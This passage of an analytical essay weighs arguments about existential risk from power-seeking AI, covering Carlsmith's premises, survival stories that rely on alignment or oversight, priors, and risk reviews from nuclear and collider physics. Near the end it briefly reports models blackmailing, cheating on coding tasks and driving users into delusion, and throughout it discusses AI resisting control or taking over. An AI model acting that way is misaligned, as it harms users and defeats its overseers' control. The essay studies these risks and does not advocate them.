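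Thorstad replies that these systems were too simple to understand what people wanted from them, whereas language models do understand. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked if it would give every living human a tumour to speed up the research. The reply was that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering.

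This answer shows that the model could recognize a bad plan, but it is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do. Thorstad himself remarks that a system that wanted to disempower humans would gain little by telling us. But his main point doesn't depend on the test. He asks for an argument that misalignment will be severe, and examples of misplaced bricks do not provide one.

Carlsmith's premises leave room for the question of degree. The third already concerns power-seeking, so the green tea system would not count against it. The fourth sets a threshold of $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the fifth is that harm on that scale would grow into the disempowerment of nearly everyone. Carlsmith calls the difference between the two very big and gives the fifth premise a probability of 40 percent. A reader who agrees with Thorstad might put it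 at 4 percent, which would cut the total probability to about half a percent. That reader would have to defend the 4 percent, but Thorstad does not have to defend any such number, because he only asks for an argument.

### Whether many stages bias the answer

Thorstad thinks the argument asks readers to accept too much, while other critics think its form makes the risk look too small. These critics worry about a "multiple stage fallacy", a term Carlsmith takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of AI risk. Carlsmith describes three ways multiplying many probabilities can mislead.

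Readers may fail to suppose that the earlier premises are true when they judge a later one. By the fourth premise, they should be imagining a world in which safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that companies are tempted to release. Harmful power-seeking is a good deal more likely there than it seems to readers who haven't imagined that world. Thorstad's restatement drops the conditions and treats the premises as separate claims. This doesn't weaken his criticism, but readers can't multiply the probabilities of those claims without first checking how the claims depend on one another.

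People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain. If a reader never gives a premise more than 90 percent, the argument can yield at most 53 percent with six premises and 35 percent with ten, however strong the evidence for each. Finally, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. Researchers might build and release a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, for example, without the strong incentives that the second premise requires.

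Carlsmith accepts the last point and describes his estimates as lower bounds for this kind of catastrophe, but he defends splitting the claim into premises. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he replies that a person who simply asks "will AI take over?" may not notice how many things would have to happen for the claim to come true. He also tried the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He admits that this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

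Shortening the argument doesn't answer the objection that its structure is wrong. Nate Soares, another of the report's critics, suggested that it may be more natural to think of the risk as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures would be enough to cause a catastrophe. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a similar worry. Carlsmith focuses on avoiding a catastrophe, while the reviewer would ask how humanity can reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. If reaching that state takes several successes, the people who expect safety are the ones with many claims to establish.

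### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), start from survival. They consider an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if one of these is false, and the paper describes four ways in which that could happen:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
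- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues say that this approach "puts the burden of proof on risk-skeptics to explain how humanity will survive". The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), agrees that it shifts the burden onto those who are confident of survival, and considers this an advantage. She says that people in the usual debate assume humanity will continue and ask what could end it, while a decision-maker using this approach assumes that powerful AI will destroy humanity and asks what could prevent that.

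To calculate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance that each story fails, supposing that the previous ones have already failed, and multiply the four results. If each story fails with probability 0.5, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. If each fails with probability 0.9, the chance is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. A strong optimist who thinks that each story has only a 0.1 chance of failing gets one in ten thousand. The optimist's risk is 6,561 times smaller than the pessimist's. (The paper prints this as a ratio between their chances of survival, but those differ by less than a factor of three.)

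Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist unreasonable and argue for a risk of at least 5 percent. Suppose you think the two plateaus together have at most an 80 percent chance of saving us. That leaves at least a 20 percent chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the risk of destruction below 5 percent, you have to be more than 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight would then succeed.

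Mathematically, this resembles Carlsmith's calculation, because in both a catastrophe requires every step to go badly. But a doubtful reader doubts the steps toward catastrophe in Carlsmith's argument and the ways of surviving in this one. Someone who, out of caution rather than any knowledge of AI, gives only 10 percent to any specific claim about its future would get a risk of one in a million from Carlsmith's six premises and 66 percent from the four survival stories.

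Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to doubt the stories. They argue that AI could help to improve AI, which makes a technical plateau less likely, and that even after a plateau, millions of systems no more intelligent than humans might be dangerous enough. A ban would have to hold worldwide, although every country could gain by breaking it. An accident might persuade people to adopt a ban, as the Hindenburg disaster led people to abandon airships, but road accidents kill over a million people a year and nobody has banned cars. Alignment requires only that AI systems have no interest in destroying us, yet they might still compete with us for resources or resist our control.

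The case against oversight rests on the length of the period Cappelen and colleagues consider, because oversight would have to keep succeeding for the next few thousand years. If it failed with a probability of one in a thousand each year, independently of other years, humanity would have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 years. That result depends heavily on independence, because the risk builds up far more slowly if a method that works one year nearly always works the next.

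The long period also makes the results hard to compare with Carlsmith's, whose premises stop at 2070. Cappelen and colleagues count near-extinction, the loss of human autonomy, and destruction by terrorists who misuse AI as failures to survive. Their 6 percent is close to his 5 percent only by coincidence.

### Two replies to the survival stories

Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that the challenges to alignment are too weak to establish much. Conflict between AI and human goals does not by itself lead to destruction. Nation-states pursue long-term goals, favour their own citizens and often come into conflict with other people, but this alone would not convince anyone that they will destroy humanity. We would want to hear about a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of the leaders who control them.

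Like Thorstad, Svarc objects that instrumental convergence leaves open how much power a system would pursue. To threaten the alignment story, one would have to defend what Svarc calls Instrumental Power Risk, the claim that for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI system's best chance of achieving everything it cares about is to pursue power even if doing so destroys humanity. This claim is close to Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and Svarc finds it much less plausible than the ordinary convergence thesis.

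Cappelen and colleagues doubt that training on human ratings can solve alignment, and they cite a DeepMind list of nearly 100 failures. Svarc also objects that half of those examples are older than this technique and that many come from quite different kinds of systems.

Cappelen and colleagues respond that their challenges were meant to lower the probability that alignment succeeds, not to prove that it will fail, and that it is enough for them if instrumental convergence lowers that probability by a few percentage points. On nation-states, they answer that deterrence keeps the peace between rivals of roughly comparable strength, and humans may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They add that people might constantly replace AI systems and frustrate their goals, and that such hostile conditions would make a desire for self-preservation more dangerous. They also cite newer experiments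 on leading models.

The reply about percentage points is reasonable, but making it means giving up much of the claim about the burden of proof. Suppose an optimist gives the plateaus an 80 percent chance of succeeding, alignment 70 percent if they fail, and oversight 20 percent if alignment fails too. The risk is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 4.8 percent. Taking five percentage points off the figure for alignment raises the risk to 5.6 percent, which is above the 5 percent line but still compatible with optimism. To raise the estimate much further, Cappelen and colleagues would have to show that the optimist was wrong to start at 70 percent.

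Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, admires the method but draws a different conclusion from it. He thinks the difficulty of defending survival stories shows that the burden falls on neither side in particular, and that both sides need strong arguments before they can be confident.

Dung's main criticism is that the four stories may not cover every way humanity could survive. For example, there might be many superhuman systems, all beyond human control and some or all misaligned, that prevent one another from taking over. Humanity would then survive without a plateau, alignment or anything we would normally call oversight. Adding an "anything else" story would not help, because nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they have not thought of. Missing stories make the risk look too high, so Dung treats the method's result as an upper bound. Arguments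 that list routes to disaster can miss some routes and make the risk look too low, so he treats their results as lower bounds.

He suggests using both. If a person's lower bound is higher than their upper bound for the same outcome over the same period, at least one of their estimates must be wrong. For example, someone might give 90 percent to each of Carlsmith's premises, which implies a risk of at least 53 percent, and also 90 percent to each survival story, which implies a risk of at most one in ten thousand. The bounds protect only against missing stories, not against bad estimates of the stories on the list.

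Cappelen and colleagues accept rival AI systems as a fifth story. If it had a 50 percent chance of success, it would lower the moderate estimate from about 6 to about 3 percent. They warn that a world with rival systems might not be safe, since misaligned systems could be more capable than aligned ones. They also concede that their method gives an upper bound in principle, but doubt that it overestimates the risk by much. They compare this to inviting a friend to a party. If you have considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, it would be odd for the friend to stay away for some other reason.

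The analogy is not very convincing. We have often seen people miss parties and know why they do, but nobody has seen a civilization live through the arrival of machines more capable than itself. A short list of ways to survive is therefore much more likely to be incomplete than a short list of reasons for missing a party.

Vredenburgh doubts that the stories are as distinct as the model requires. AI might slowly weaken many connected institutions until a shock makes them all fail, as in a financial crisis, and a technical plateau might not prevent this. Cappelen and colleagues reply that systems capable of causing extinction in this way, even over centuries, would not count as having reached a plateau. This definition keeps the model consistent but makes a plateau harder to achieve, so anyone who adopts it should give the plateau story a lower probability.

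### The same beliefs in either form

In his appendix, Carlsmith negates each of his premises. The first becomes the claim that it will not be possible and affordable to build the relevant systems by 2070, which he gives 35 percent. He gives the other five 20, 60, 35, 60 and 5 percent. The six negations are in effect survival stories, and the chance that all of them fail is the same 5 percent as before. In a footnote to their preprint, Cappelen and colleagues observe that negating any premise in an earlier argument of Dung's produces a survival story.

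The form of the argument should not change the answer of anyone whose beliefs are consistent. The cautious person who gave 10 percent to everything was inconsistent, because the probability that powerful systems will be possible and the probability that they won't be have to add up to 100 percent. Doubting both may still feel modest, and going through the argument in both forms is a good way to catch the mistake.

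In a debate, the form of the argument still determines who has to defend a position. A critic of Carlsmith's premises can raise doubts about each one without explaining how humanity will survive. The same critic, when presented with the survival stories, has to choose one and defend it. This may well improve the discussion by bringing out assumptions the critic would otherwise have left unstated, but it adds no evidence about AI. Carlsmith's 40 percent probability that alignment will be difficult becomes 60 percent when he negates the premise, and he needs the same reasons for either number.

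## Where belief should start for an unprecedented risk

People's prior for the claim that AI systems will seek power affects how much evidence they need to accept or reject it. Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) observes that these priors vary widely. Some people who worry about misaligned AI ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone. They seem to him to start with a credence not far from 50 percent and to need evidence to lower it. Garfinkel starts with a low credence and feels that others need to persuade him to raise it.

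### The arithmetic of two starting points

The burden is easiest to work out with odds. A probability of 1 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 99, 10 percent is 1 to 9, and 50 percent is 1 to 1. Bayes' rule for updating a belief then takes a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Someone who starts at 1 percent and someone who starts at 50 percent need evidence of nearly equal strength to reach 10 percent. The first needs a likelihood ratio of 11 to raise the odds from 1/99 to 1/9, so the evidence must be eleven times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The second needs a ratio of 1/9 to lower the odds from 1 to 1/9, so the evidence must be nine times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true.

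Now suppose both people learn of four independent findings and agree that each is twice as probable if AI systems seek power as if they don't. The combined likelihood ratio is 16, which raises the first person's estimate from 1 percent to about 14 percent and the second's from 50 percent to about 94 percent. Their odds still differ by a factor of 99, as they did at the start. Priors matter most when nobody can get much stronger evidence, since a ratio of 10,000 would raise the two estimates to about 99 and 99.99 percent, and the difference would hardly matter.

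Garfinkel thinks AI is such a case. Climate researchers have somewhat trustworthy models and evidence of the effects of past large temperature changes. For misaligned AI, he lists fuzzy analogies, abstract arguments with ambiguous concepts, the behaviour of systems that play video games, and the single example of human evolution. (Researchers have since added experiments on language models.) He suspects that the weakness of this evidence explains part of the worry. A person who first hears of a possible threat to human survival might reasonably give it about a 10 percent chance. Closer study would probably lower that figure for most threats, but people who cannot study a threat closely will keep worrying about it.

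Garfinkel argues that people shouldn't relax now just because clearer thinking would probably reassure them, and the arithmetic supports him. If someone who puts the risk at 10 percent expects a full analysis to lower the figure to 1 percent with probability 0.9, they must also expect it to raise the figure to 91 percent with probability 0.1, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 91 = 10. The original 10 percent already includes the likely reassurance. This reasoning can't justify the 10 percent itself, however, and Garfinkel admits that it is unclear how to choose a prior for AI, and even a bit unclear what "prior" means here.

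### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's reply

In 2023, opinions on AI risk ranged from Eliezer Yudkowsky's certainty of doom to the psychologist Steven Pinker's dismissal of all the arguments for it. *Wizards and prophets of AI* lists these views and describes the deepest disagreement as epistemic. An exchange that year between the economist Tyler Cowen and the blogger Scott Alexander supports this, because they argued mainly about what to believe when nobody can predict far ahead.

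In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) points out that nobody at the beginning of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, "where all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He also distrusts long arguments for catastrophe. He thinks people who keep arguing about the future tend to talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than a complicated world that holds together. He still supports alignment work and has funded some of it.

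In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander replies that it is a fallacy to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what was about to happen, or find that reassuring. He then tries several ways to turn Cowen's uncertainty into a low probability of disaster.

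One way to set a starting probability is to count possible futures. The aliens might want to study us, share their technology, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus. If we can list a hundred such possibilities, the chance that they kill us seems to be only 1 percent. Anyone could lower that figure by adding other harmless reasons for a visit. Alexander objects that the possibilities on such a list are not equally specific or equally likely. Extra ways of counting sheep caused the same problem for the theorem about optimal policies.

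Cowen's view has a related weakness, although he does not present the view as a count. If a hundred specific futures each have a probability of 1 percent and forty of them end with humans disempowered, the probability of disempowerment is 40 percent. He is also not consistently agnostic, since he expects AI to do considerably more good than harm. That is a forecast about the long-term effects of a radical technology, and it needs as much support as a pessimist's forecast.

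His remark about long arguments is more convincing. If clever people could tell a fluent story of AI catastrophe whether or not the danger was real, then the story's existence has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk. Its premises may still be true, and people can check them one at a time.

### Past inventions and successor species

A more promising way to defend a low prior is to start from a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture began, and none of them killed everyone. Alexander answers with about a dozen occasions when one species in the human family gave rise to a more intelligent one. In his telling, the successor wiped out its predecessor every time. The base rate is near zero for the inventions and near 100 percent for the species. Users of the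 forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". Alexander offers the species comparison only to show that choosing a reference class takes as much argument as estimating the risk in any other way.

In a rough calculation, the risk from AI depends heavily on whether it is compared with past inventions or with successor species. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a rate from a short record, adds one imaginary case of each outcome to the tally. A hundred harmless inventions then give the next one a risk of 1/102, or about 1 percent, and twelve lethal successors give a risk of 13/14, or about 93 percent. Giving the successor species a weight of 10 percent, and the inventions the rest, produces a risk of about 10 percent. A weight of 35 percent produces about 33 percent, which is Alexander's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction,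 though he does not derive it this way.

Both records have flaws. Anyone who counts past inventions will find that humanity survived them all, because nobody would be left to count if one had killed everyone. Near misses would still show up in the record, though. The evidence from species is weaker still. A species that gradually evolves into its successor has not been killed by it. Nobody designed *Homo habilis*, whereas developers choose which AI systems to keep and can discard those they see misbehave. On the other hand, past inventions such as the printing press could not make plans, as advanced AI might. Whether advanced AI will resemble a tool or a rival is a large part of the disagreement, so a base rate that assumes either answer cannot settle it.

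### Fifty percent for total ignorance

Alexander also says that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", you should assign it a 50 percent probability, and that you need a specific argument to choose any other number.

The rule of dividing probability evenly among the possibilities gives different answers depending on how one lists them. Suppose every bloxor must be exactly one of greeblic, plonic and wuddish. Someone who gives each possibility 50 percent, because it is either true or false, has assigned 150 percent in total. Similarly, if the question is whether AI systems will take control from humans, the rule gives a takeover 50 percent. If the possible outcomes are that humans keep control, that they share it with AI systems and that AI systems take it, the rule gives a takeover 33 percent. Dates also cause trouble, because someone who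 gives 50 percent to a takeover before 2050 and 50 percent to one before 2100 has ruled out a takeover in between.

Starting at 50 percent because you don't know the answer is not neutral. That rule treats "yes" and "no" as two equally likely scenarios, so Alexander's own complaint about counting alien visits applies to it. He does not use the rule to get his 33 percent, which he says comes from thinking about the question a lot. Few people who discuss AI are totally ignorant of it anyway.

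### Whether the claim is extraordinary

Sceptics sometimes cite the maxim, popularised by the astronomer Carl Sagan, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. If "extraordinary" means "with a very low prior", the maxim follows from Bayes' rule. A claim that starts at one in a million needs a likelihood ratio of about a million to reach 50 percent. But the maxim is no help in deciding which claims should start that low.

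In *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, a LessWrong user argues that AI risk is the ordinary claim and that the safety of AI is the extreme one. The argument starts from five supposed axioms:

- AI gets better and never worse.
- Intelligence always helps.
- Nobody knows how to align AI.
- Resources are finite.
- Nobody can stop an AI that has become more intelligent than humans.

One commenter answers that every rational person sees their own conclusions as natural consequences of the evidence, so by this standard nobody would ever make an extraordinary claim. The commenter also finds the axioms less simple than they look. For example, AI might keep improving without soon surpassing humans, and the step from finite resources to conflict relies on assumptions about the AI's goals. Another commenter argues that companies can sell only systems that respond reasonably well to users' wishes,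 so commercial systems are already aligned well enough for their purpose. A further argument would be needed to show that this alignment won't improve along with the systems' abilities.

The first commenter still thinks the claim is ordinary, because most people already believe AI is dangerous. Public opinion may affect which side has to persuade the other in a debate, but it is weak evidence about a technology that few people have studied.

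The claim sounds extraordinary largely because it involves people building machines more capable than themselves. Some AI companies say they expect to do this. For anyone who believes them, the remaining question is whether humans would stay in control. Keeping control of more capable machines would be as unprecedented as losing control of the future to them. One of the two must happen if such machines are built, so the lack of precedent can't make both improbable.

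A clean record is evidence of safety only if there were chances for something to go wrong. A driver has good reason to trust a bridge that ten thousand lorries have crossed without accident, but the absence of accidents on a bridge nobody has crossed is no reason to trust it. Lack of precedent justifies keeping one's credence well away from 0 and 100 percent until somebody produces a specific argument, and being ready to change it. Someone who gives AI takeover a 10 percent chance based on a few analogies should react strongly to a few good experiments, while a gambler who gives a well-tested die a 1 in 6 chance of landing on four should barely react to a few throws.

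### What a reassuring calculation is worth

Sometimes a specific argument does justify a very low credence. Physicists have produced such arguments about disasters that had never happened, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask how much reassurance they can give. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the reassuring argument is sound. Experts who calculate a risk of one in a billion have estimated P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound. What everyone else wants to know is

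P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, a thousand times the experts' figure. If the catastrophe did happen, it would be far more likely that the argument was flawed than that it was sound and a one-in-a-billion accident had occurred.

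A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, make dosing errors in roughly 1 to 2 percent of cases. Yet physicists sometimes give probabilities far smaller than any error rate could support. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford.

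The result also depends on P(*X* | not *A*). This is the probability one would give the catastrophe after learning that the argument had failed, so it is very close to a prior. Ord and colleagues call it the hardest quantity to estimate. If it is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total risk is about two in a billion, and the possible flaw in the argument no longer accounts for most of it. Someone who already thought the catastrophe far-fetched can therefore accept the formula and still not worry much.

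One objection is that a flaw might mean the risk is lower than the experts calculated. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any other value would be higher. For the same reason, possible flaws pull extremely high estimates down. If an argument puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 99.9 percent but has a 10 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk is 10 percent if it is flawed, then the overall risk is about 91 percent. With the same assumptions, an argument that puts the risk at 0.1 percent gives an overall risk of about 1.1 percent. Estimates in the middle change much less, so this reasoning can't turn a 10 percent risk into a 50 percent one.

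Another worry is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to bring disaster. This seems right, and it places a modest burden on whoever raises the alarm to describe a mechanism before anyone else needs to rule it out.

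### The Trinity test

Physicists in the Manhattan Project could describe how an atomic explosion might burn the whole atmosphere. The explosion might heat the air until nitrogen nuclei fused, and the energy from that reaction might heat more air and spread the fusion. In a 1991 interview that the forum user undefined314 quotes, the physicist Hans Bethe recalled that Edward Teller put Emil Konopinski to work on the problem.

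Konopinski, Teller and the physicist Cloyd Marvin compared the energy the nuclear reactions would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. Where they lacked measurements, such as how readily nitrogen nuclei react, they deliberately chose values that made ignition more likely. The losses still exceeded the gains. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, and that an unlimited reaction was even less likely. Kent (2003) recounts in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that they also noted a "distant probability" that the atmosphere might burn in some more complicated way, and that they wanted further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

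*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) presents the test as having gone ahead despite the report's inconclusive ending. But the report is from 1946, and the team fired the Trinity device on July 16, 1945 (*A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, 2021). The report's wording doesn't show exactly what the scientists believed that morning. Bethe remembered the question as settled, but he was speaking more than four decades later.

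Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he had decided to call off the test if anyone proved that the chance of global catastrophe exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Kent cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number, and the report contains nothing like it. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

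If Compton described his rule accurately, the burden fell on anyone who feared a catastrophe, because only proof of danger would have stopped him. In practice, the project did most of what it would have had to do if the burden had been on the builders. Its physicists looked for the danger and made assumptions that favoured finding it. But they worked in secret, so the people whose lives were at stake could neither check the calculation nor object to the threshold.

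Weapons scientists were capable of error. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), George Kistiakowsky ignored the official estimates, expected Trinity to yield about 1 kiloton, and watched from an earthen mound five miles away. The test yielded 18.6 kilotons. Ord and colleagues find the Castle Bravo test of 1954 more worrying, because it yielded 15 megatons when its designers had predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the physics but had left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model. Pessimistic assumptions like Konopinski's protect against a bad measurement but give little protection against a reaction that nobody thought to include.

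### The collider reviews

Around 2000, physicists had to answer similar fears in public about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which was about to start at the Brookhaven laboratory in New York. Some people worried that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of the same. Two groups of physicists who reviewed the danger gave theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets could not exist or form, and both also looked for natural experiments. High-energy cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. If collisions in space produced dangerous strangelets, the strangelets should have destroyed stars often enough for astronomers to notice.

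One group used the survival of the Moon to calculate upper bounds on the risk over ten years of operation. The bounds ranged from about 2 in 10 billion to about 1 in 10,000, depending on the assumptions, and the group wrote that even the weaker ones left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected that no sane person would try to reassure the public with a 1 in 10,000 bound on destroying the Earth. He also stressed the difference between a bound and an estimate. A bound is the largest risk that the evidence does not exclude, and the true risk may be zero.

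After Kent's criticism, the group tightened its bounds by about a factor of ten, dropped the reassuring language and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. It now relied only on the theoretical arguments, which most physicists find convincing. But as Kent understood it, the US government had approved the experiments partly based on the first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get approval again. The laboratory had accepted that it must show the collider was safe, but physicists and administrators had chosen the standard of proof themselves. Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable risks in advance, through a debate that included experts with no stake in the experiment.

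Yudkowsky drew a harsher comparison in 2008. According to a summary by MinibearRex (2012), *[SEQ RERUN] LA-602 vs RHIC Review*, he saw Konopinski's report as a genuine discussion of the danger and the collider review as public relations. The language Kent criticized lends some support to this view. But it was easier for Konopinski and his colleagues to be candid, because their report was classified and they had no public to reassure.

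The Brookhaven reviews also contained a subtler mistake, which no one noticed until the collider had been running for five years. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if chance collisions often destroyed planets, any observers would find themselves on a planet that had survived. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and so is humanity's survival of its past inventions, for much the same reason. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

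For the more powerful Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the worry was black holes. Steven Giddings and Mangano answered it in 2008 with three arguments, each of which would still work if the previous ones failed:

- Any black holes should evaporate almost at once.
- Stable black holes from the collider could be dangerous, while those made by cosmic rays were harmless, only if they quickly lost their electric charge. Current physics suggests that stable black holes would not.
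- If they did, they would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume the Earth or already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see.

Ord and colleagues admired this design because independent arguments are less likely to all be wrong. They still wanted people from outside physics to examine the remaining risk. The collider has since run for years without harm, but we can't tell from that whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion.

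### What the physicists had

Konopinski could do his calculation because physicists already had tested theories of how nuclei collide and how hot matter radiates. The collider reviewers could look at the Moon, which has survived a long bombardment by cosmic rays. AI developers have no comparable theory that predicts from a system's training what goals it will have, let alone what it will do when it first has a real chance to gain power. The theorems about power-seeking don't fill this gap, because they depend on assumptions about which goals training would leave open. Developers also have no natural evidence comparable to the Moon's survival.

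Häggström compares the ending of Konopinski's report with OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources, and called for further research. The wording is similar, but Konopinski's calculation applied to bombs nobody had yet exploded, while OpenAI's tests covered one model and could reveal little about its successors.

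*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) argues that the difference between AI and better-understood risks is one of degree. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise, contested probabilities based on expert judgement. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. There had been too few flights to measure the risk, but the engineers' figure was much closer to the shuttle's eventual record of two catastrophic failures in 135 flights.

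Price is right that judgement can be useful without a large statistical record. He also concedes that expertise was exceptionally clear-cut in the Challenger case, because the engineers who opposed the launch had designed the part that failed. In AI, there are major figures on both sides, and nobody designs a trained system's objectives the way engineers design a seal. Price adds that the enormous stakes should lower the bar for taking the risk seriously, but the stakes affect how we should respond to a given probability, not how high that probability is.

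Without a tested theory, no one can justify putting the chance of dangerous power-seeking at one in a million or at 99 percent. Analogies with inventions or extinct species do little to narrow the wide range between those figures. For someone who starts at 1 percent and someone who starts at 50 percent to both end up near 10 percent, most of the evidence that moves them will have to come from the behaviour of trained systems.

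## The demand for positive evidence

Sceptics complain that people who expect an AI catastrophe offer very little evidence from trained systems. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this complaint more carefully than most. They run the AI company Mechanize and begin by saying that critics tell them their work will destroy the world. Their commercial interest in the critics being wrong is a good reason to check their claims, but not to dismiss their arguments.

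Barnett and colleagues criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems trained by anything like today's methods will have preferences very different from ours, and that once these systems are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. The book compares training to natural selection. Yudkowsky and Soares think predicting what training will make an AI system want is as hard as it would have been to predict that natural selection would produce creatures who enjoy ice cream. Barnett and colleagues looked for experiments on real systems in the chapter that makes this case, but instead found a dialogue between two aliens and a story about a fictional company with an AI called Mink.

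### A theory that could turn out wrong

Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about systems that come before superintelligence. They say it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as evidence. But if a theory of deep learning predicts only what superintelligent systems will do, testing it requires building one, which would kill everyone if the theory is right. They call such a theory "functionally unfalsifiable".

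Other sceptics ask for stronger evidence. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls existential risk from AI an extraordinary claim and asks for rigorous studies that have stood up to scrutiny and replication before anyone takes drastic action. By that standard, a correct prediction about one model would count for little until other researchers had repeated the study, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. A commenter objects that keeping the status quo is also a decision, which people have to make with whatever information they have. The author answers that money not spent on AI could go to causes with better evidence. Someone could agree with that and still think an AI takeover quite likely. Barnett and colleagues are asking about belief rather than spending, and their demand is easier to meet.

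Barnett and colleagues also think the worried side dismisses good behaviour too easily. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. In their view, many goals could lead a system to play a friendly role, and most of them would turn out badly. Barnett and colleagues reply with the example of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. Many goals could also explain the cookies, from generosity to a plot to poison everyone, but without specific evidence of a plot, the poisoning theory is implausible. They think it is likewise implausible, without specific evidence, that AI systems in millions of conversations are hiding a plan to kill us.

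The cookie example works because we know a lot about coworkers. People eat office cookies all the time, poisoners are extremely rare, and a colleague who wanted to poison people could have done it last week. A closer comparison for AI might be a new cashier who has stolen nothing but has never been alone with the till. It would be unfair to assume that the cashier is a thief, and Barnett and colleagues are right that mere possibility doesn't justify a high credence. But they need more than the absence of a known plot to justify a very low one.

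### Explaining the evidence afterwards

Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of fitting their theory to events. The pair wrote about alignment long before language models existed. According to the essay, they foresaw neither these models nor how easy it would be to make such capable systems behave in a friendly way. When new evidence seemed to contradict their theory, they said it had fit the theory all along.

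Yudkowsky and Soares do cite real systems, mostly in the book's online appendix. They list six kinds of bad behaviour, including blackmail by one model, regular cheating on coding tasks by another, and chatbots that drove users into delusion. They say this is just what we would expect if AI systems had "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare and, above all, humanlike. The LessWrong user S.K., who replied to the essay line by line, mentions some less humanlike examples, such as GPT-4o's obsession with spirals. S.K. also doubts that human drives would be very reassuring, given what humans have done to one another. That doubt seems right, because the risk argument depends on systems that want something we don't and would take control to get it, and plenty of human dictators fit that description.

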